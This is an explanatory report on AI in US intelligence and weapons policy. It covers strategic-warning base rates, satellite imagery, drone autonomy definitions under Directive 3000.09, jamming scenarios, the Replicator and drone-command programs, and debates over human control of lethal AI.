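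SCSP puts more weight on what the software can do for the officer. Its 2025 paper "The Digital Case Officer", mentioned in a footnote to the same article, outlines a human-machine team for recruiting and handling spies. The two positions are partly compatible, because software could help an officer choose whom to approach, and the officer would still have to win that person's trust. But if an officer relies on software to find sources, an adversary has a reason to feed the software false ones.

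### Strategic warning

Strategic warning means telling a government about a crisis such as a war or coup early enough for it to act. In episode 76, from May 2025, Nandita Balakrishnan of SCSP and Anna Knack of the Alan Turing Institute discussed whether AI could help. Balakrishnan had been a political analyst at the CIA, according to the Defense Writers Group (2025). She and Usher had briefed the group on the same work in April.

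Current AI systems "still struggle to reliably predict unforeseen geopolitical flashpoints", according to SCSP's summary of *Applying AI to Strategic Warning*, the report behind the episode. The report proposes a three-phase plan that begins with an overhaul of data infrastructure and leads to simulations of complex conflicts. In *Transatlantic cooperation on AI essential to head off global shocks*, The Stack reported that the Turing Institute wanted a "Moonshot" effort by the United States, Britain and their allies. The Stack doubted that Washington was receptive to the idea.

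The full report, SCSP's *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (2025), singles out two challenges. The first is that the data are scarce, inconsistent and difficult to combine. A program that predicts coups has only a few hundred to learn from, many from before the internet, compared with the millions of sentences available to a translation program. The second is modeling what individuals will decide. Satellites can show an army gathering at a border, but the decision to invade may rest with one person who has not yet made it.

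Rare events cause a further difficulty. In an invented example, 10 out of 1,000 country-months (one country watched for one month) contain a crisis. A model catches 90 percent of the crises and raises a false alarm in 5 percent of the quiet months.

- It gives 9 true warnings, since 90 percent of 10 is 9.
- It gives about 50 false ones, since 5 percent of the 990 quiet months is 49.5.

Only 9 of the 59 or so warnings are right, or about 15 percent. Yet the model is correct in about 95 percent of all country-months, a figure a vendor could truthfully advertise, while a model that never warned of anything would be correct in 99 percent. For half of its warnings to be right at the same detection rate, the model could raise false alarms in at most about 0.9 percent of quiet months.

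Such a model could still be useful. It flags 59 of 1,000 country-months and catches nine of the ten crises. The 50 false alarms are acceptable if a warning only means that an analyst spends an afternoon taking a second look. But if each warning means evacuating an embassy, officials will stop acting on them long before the ninth real crisis.

Better AI would lower both error rates, and models have improved a great deal since the report came out in April 2025. But crises would still be rare, which limits how fast anyone can find out whether a model works. At the rate in the example, an agency that watched 50 countries for a year would see about six crises, too few to distinguish a model that catches 90 percent of them from one that catches 70 percent. A correct warning can also look false if a government acts on it and prevents the crisis, such as a coup.

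### Satellites, imagery and wartime use

Satellite tracking suits software much better, because there are plenty of examples to learn from and the next radar observation will show if the software has put a satellite in the wrong place. In episode 92, General Jay Raymond, the first head of the US Space Force, said that the number of active satellites had grown from 1,500 in 2019 to nearly 13,000. He said the service uses AI and digital twins (computer models of real objects) to manage the crowding and follow "nesting doll" satellites, which can release others in orbit.

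Will Marshall of Planet Labs made a similar case for imagery in episode 93. His company photographs the whole Earth daily. AI searches the pictures for threats and can "tip" a drone, which means flagging a place for a closer look. A false alarm wastes one drone flight. Marshall also pointed out that journalists and aid groups can use the same unclassified images to check some of what officials claim. He sells the images, but his point about outside checking holds no matter who supplies them.

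By 2026 the American military was using AI for intelligence work at wartime scale. During a 38-day air campaign against Iran, AI combined targeting data in real time to support strikes on roughly 13,000 targets, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence But Not the System Around It*. That is about 340 targets a day. The number is good evidence that the military relies on the software, but its accuracy is hard to judge from that number alone, which doesn't show how many identifications were mistaken or how long a person spent on each.

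The article argues that the rest of the intelligence system has not kept pace. It describes a hypothetical ambassador who questions an AI system and receives a "validated assessment" in the 30 minutes before a meeting, and says that elements of this already exist. People are needed for the validation, however, and half an hour leaves little time to check the original sources.

Ordinary analysts have had more limited access to AI. When Mapes spoke in the spring of 2026, the Gemini model on GenAI.mil could handle sensitive but unclassified material, and he expected models for every classification level within months. Until then, an all-source analyst at the Pentagon could use the site for background reading and routine drafting, but not for work with the secret reports that make up much of the job. The revolution in analysis that SCSP described in 2024 depends on those reports.

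## Drones and autonomy in weapons

Drones vary in how many decisions a person makes, from nearly all to nearly none. A pilot steers a remotely piloted drone by radio, watches its camera feed and decides when it strikes. A self-navigating drone finds its own way, but a person still chooses what it attacks. The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by ...", a definition that Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* examines.

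The Pentagon classifies a weapon as autonomous or *semi-autonomous* by who selects its targets, not by how it navigates. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets, or a specific group of targets, that an operator has selected. A drone that flies 500 kilometers on its own to hit a bridge an officer picked is therefore semi-autonomous, while a gun bolted to a ship's deck is autonomous if it picks its own targets.

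Whether a weapon operates autonomously can depend on military procedure as well as engineering. Anduril's Altius drone can reportedly carry out a whole attack unaided, but in 2023 the company's chief executive said that an operator still had to approve each strike. The military could therefore make some semi-autonomous weapons autonomous by dropping the approval requirement, without buying new equipment.

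### When jamming cuts the link

Suppose an operator picks out an enemy truck on her screen and orders an attack. A minute before impact, jamming cuts the radio link. The drone's camera has already locked on to the truck, so the drone follows and hits it, and nobody could have called off the attack in that last minute.

This drone is semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definition because a person chose the truck. Such weapons already exist. Early versions of the Switchblade 600 attack drone could pursue a selected target after losing contact, according to Just Security. In June 2025, Ukraine struck airfields deep inside Russia with drones that could also keep going without a signal.

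Suppose jamming cuts a drone off from its operator while it is attacking a truck, and the truck then pulls up beside a clinic. The drone is still attacking the target its operator chose, but she might have aborted the attack if she had seen the clinic. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, requires a weapon to end an attack or get more input from its operator if it cannot complete the attack within the time, area and other limits its commander intended. A jammed drone cannot get input, so it should break off, but it will do so only if its software can recognize the clinic or somebody marked the area as off limits before launch.

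If the drone instead loses the truck behind some trees and attacks another truck of the same model, it has selected a target by itself and acted as an autonomous weapon. The directive's original 2012 version already listed jamming among the causes of failures that could lead to unintended attacks, as the Federation of American Scientists noted.

### Hinote, Ryan and Gury

In March 2024, Meserve interviewed Clint Hinote, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, and Mick Ryan, a retired Australian major general, about uncrewed systems. The interview, SCSP's *Clint Hinote and Mick Ryan on Uncrewed Systems* (2024), was about a paper they had written for SCSP, where both were senior defense advisers.

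*Empowering the Edge* (Hinote and Ryan, 2024) draws most of its evidence from Ukraine. It cites an estimate that Ukrainian forces were losing about 10,000 drones a month. Troops could find a target and attack it within three to five minutes, which made it dangerous for soldiers to gather in large numbers. But Russian jamming cut the links between drones and pilots, and both armies learned to locate drone crews by their radio signals and shell them. Many drones needed at least one operator each, which the paper calls expensive, hard to staff and tactically vulnerable.

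In the paper, Hinote and Ryan mainly argue that junior officers at the front should control drones directly and act without waiting for permission, because cheap drones, shared sensor data and digital maps give them a view of the fighting at least as good as headquarters has. They complain that many American commanders do not really believe in delegating this much, and that no US unit had trained with drones on the scale used in Ukraine.

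Some of their recommendations anticipate the 2025 acquisition reform, such as describing a military problem to companies instead of issuing a fixed requirement. Others are specific to drones:

- The Pentagon should compare what a drone mission costs with what it forces the enemy to spend.
- Units should train with commercial drones now, even if they would fight with different ones.
- Research laboratories should experiment with swarms, in which one person or a small team oversees many drones.

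The paper says little about human control. It calls for leaders to be able to control drones "as needed" but does not say when a person must approve an attack, and it never mentions Directive 3000.09. It lists "degrees of autonomy" among the design trade-offs that companies should explain, along with weight, speed and range. This is reasonable for comparing products, but autonomy, unlike weight, also affects who answers for a mistaken strike.

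Ryan returned in episode 62 to discuss adaptation in Ukraine. Episode 73 featured Ryan Gury, whose company PDW makes drones. One proposal in Hinote and Ryan's paper would affect companies like PDW. The government would choose the best design and then let other companies compete to manufacture it. A small firm could then win without owning a large factory, but a competitor might build its drone.

### The case for autonomy

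The argument for more autonomy is that cheap drones let an army fight in large numbers, that operators and radio links limit those numbers, and that software can remove the limit while still letting a person exercise judgment before launch. The written record of episode 41 does not show whether Meserve challenged any of these claims.

There is plenty of evidence that quantity matters in drone warfare. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, drones carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine, and in October 2025 Russia's air campaign against Ukrainian cities used nearly 24 drones for every missile. Drones also keep people out of danger, and protecting people takes a lot of resources. When Iran shot down an American fighter in April 2026, the US military used 155 aircraft to rescue its crew of two.

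Despite such figures, Mandle (2026), writing for the Army War College, argues that drones have brought tactical gains without fundamentally changing how wars are fought or how they end, and that the Pentagon should also spend on the readiness of its conventional forces. Hinote and Ryan partly agree, writing that drones do not transform war by themselves. The Hoover Institution's *The Arsenal of Democracy* also warns that existing American and European producers lack the capacity to make advanced drones even in the thousands.

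Operators are a bottleneck. By CSIS's count, a strike by one small drone takes three to six people, including a pilot, someone watching the sensors, an engineer and a commander. Software that flies the drone could replace the pilot, but somebody would still have to attach the explosive. Drones can also resist jamming without autonomy. Some drones in Ukraine trail a fiber-optic cable, which a jammer cannot affect, and engineers can harden a radio link. But a cable restricts the drone's range, and hardening adds cost and weight, which matter most on the cheapest drones.

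Sources disagree about how far software has already removed the limit. CSIS says that no army has fielded a drone that can do the whole job alone, and that Russia's V2U comes closest. Ukrainian intelligence calls the V2U autonomous, according to Just Security. Swarms are even less mature. The Hoover Institution expects them to keep facing problems of scale and to be more vulnerable to defenses than individual drones, but Hinote and Ryan argue that a swarm can include decoys and lose a few members without serious harm. CSIS adds that Russia learns from every flight, so the United States should at least experiment in its own exercises. Such experiments would help without committing anyone to using the weapon in a war.

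The claim about human judgment is the weakest of the four. If one person supervises 20 drones and all of them find targets in the same minute, she has three seconds for each. Supervision in flight can then become a formality. Much therefore depends on what she decided before launch, and that decision can go out of date. Just Security describes a hypothetical swarm sent to attack a particular formation of tanks seen 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time it arrives. It is unclear whether the swarm would be allowed to hunt for them one by one, or whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible for an unlawful strike.

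Defenders of autonomy can reply that a gunner cannot recall a shell either, and that a commander can restrict a weapon's area, flight time and targets. Israel's Harpy drone, in use since the early 1990s, searches only for enemy radar transmitters, which give off a recognizable signal. This reply is convincing for a ten-minute flight against warships on open sea, but much less so for an hour's search for trucks in a town, where civilians also drive trucks and the streets change from minute to minute.

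### Directive 3000.09

The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to a weapon's use of force. It does not define "appropriate". American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that this was deliberate, because the right level depends on the weapon and the setting. The standard therefore doesn't require a person to approve each shot.

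The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons requires senior officials to review most new ones twice. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a weapon before formal development, and a similar group must approve it before fielding. Several types are exempt, including semi-autonomous weapons and supervised systems that defend a base or ship against incoming missiles. When the Pentagon issued the current version of the policy in January 2023, an official stressed that it did not prohibit any particular weapon, Breaking Defense reported.

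The drone in the jamming example would thus not need the senior review as long as it attacked only targets that a person had selected. It would still need realistic testing against an enemy who fights back. Under the directive, the operational test office, which Hegseth cut by about half, judges those tests for major programs.

In June 2026 President Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the directive had become central to a fierce debate in Washington over whether existing safeguards on the military's use of AI were adequate. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the early September deadline, and the latest public version appears to be from 2023.

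CSIS wants the update to cover software that selects targets and assigns them to other weapons. For example, a program could pick 300 targets overnight and pass each to an ordinary missile. A reviewer who looked only at the missiles would find nothing autonomous. Including the program would close that gap, but it would also bring far more software under review when the department wants to move faster.

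### From Replicator to a drone command

Replicator was the Pentagon's first attempt to buy cheap drones in bulk. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, announced in August 2023 that the program would field thousands of them within 18 to 24 months. Hinote and Ryan thought it was entirely consistent with the lessons of Ukraine but warned against treating it as a purchase separate from training and tactics. Bajak (2023), in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, reported that it faced immense technological and personnel challenges. By the August 2025 deadline, the program had reportedly delivered only hundreds of drones.

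The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, with a budget of $225 million, replaced Replicator late in 2025. The Pentagon asked Congress for about $54 billion for the group in fiscal 2027, roughly 240 times as much. CSIS considers buying drones easier than getting them to work together. Each manufacturer supplies control software that works only with its own products, and each military service is building a separate system to connect them. More money could therefore leave units with more incompatible drones.

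Hegseth has tried to put someone in charge of the military's scattered drone efforts. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reported that in July 2026 he ordered the creation of a single portfolio manager for uncrewed systems and the defenses against them. On September 30 he proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. The Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by January 7, 2027, and wants the command to begin operating by October 1, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

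Congress must authorize a new command of this kind, but the memo says Hegseth can delegate his existing authorities if legislation does not pass. The command's mission statement stresses speed, scale and "winning the cost exchange", much as Hinote and Ryan had urged. It does not address human judgment, which is covered in other documents.

### Limits from companies and other governments

Because the directive does not ban any weapon, a supplier's terms of use can be stricter than the Pentagon's own policy. In February 2026 the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic fell out over several matters, including the use of Anthropic's model, Claude, in fully autonomous weapons.

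The June memorandum favored the government's position on that question. According to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, the memorandum seeks to stop vendors from disabling or degrading an AI system or blocking its use, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. A democratic argument for this is that voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. However, a developer may know better than its customer where a model fails, and a rule against vendor restrictions gives the customer less reason to listen to the developer.

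International limits are weaker. Critics have asked governments to regulate or ban lethal autonomous weapons on ethical grounds, but governments have not agreed on a definition, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The United Nations had hoped for a binding treaty by 2026, but its group of experts was still discussing draft text, including definitions, in 2025.

In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, noted that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. In its own account, China said only that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Without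 a text, neither government can hold the other to a particular meaning of "take part", which covers both an officer who approves every strike and one who approves a swarm once, before launch.
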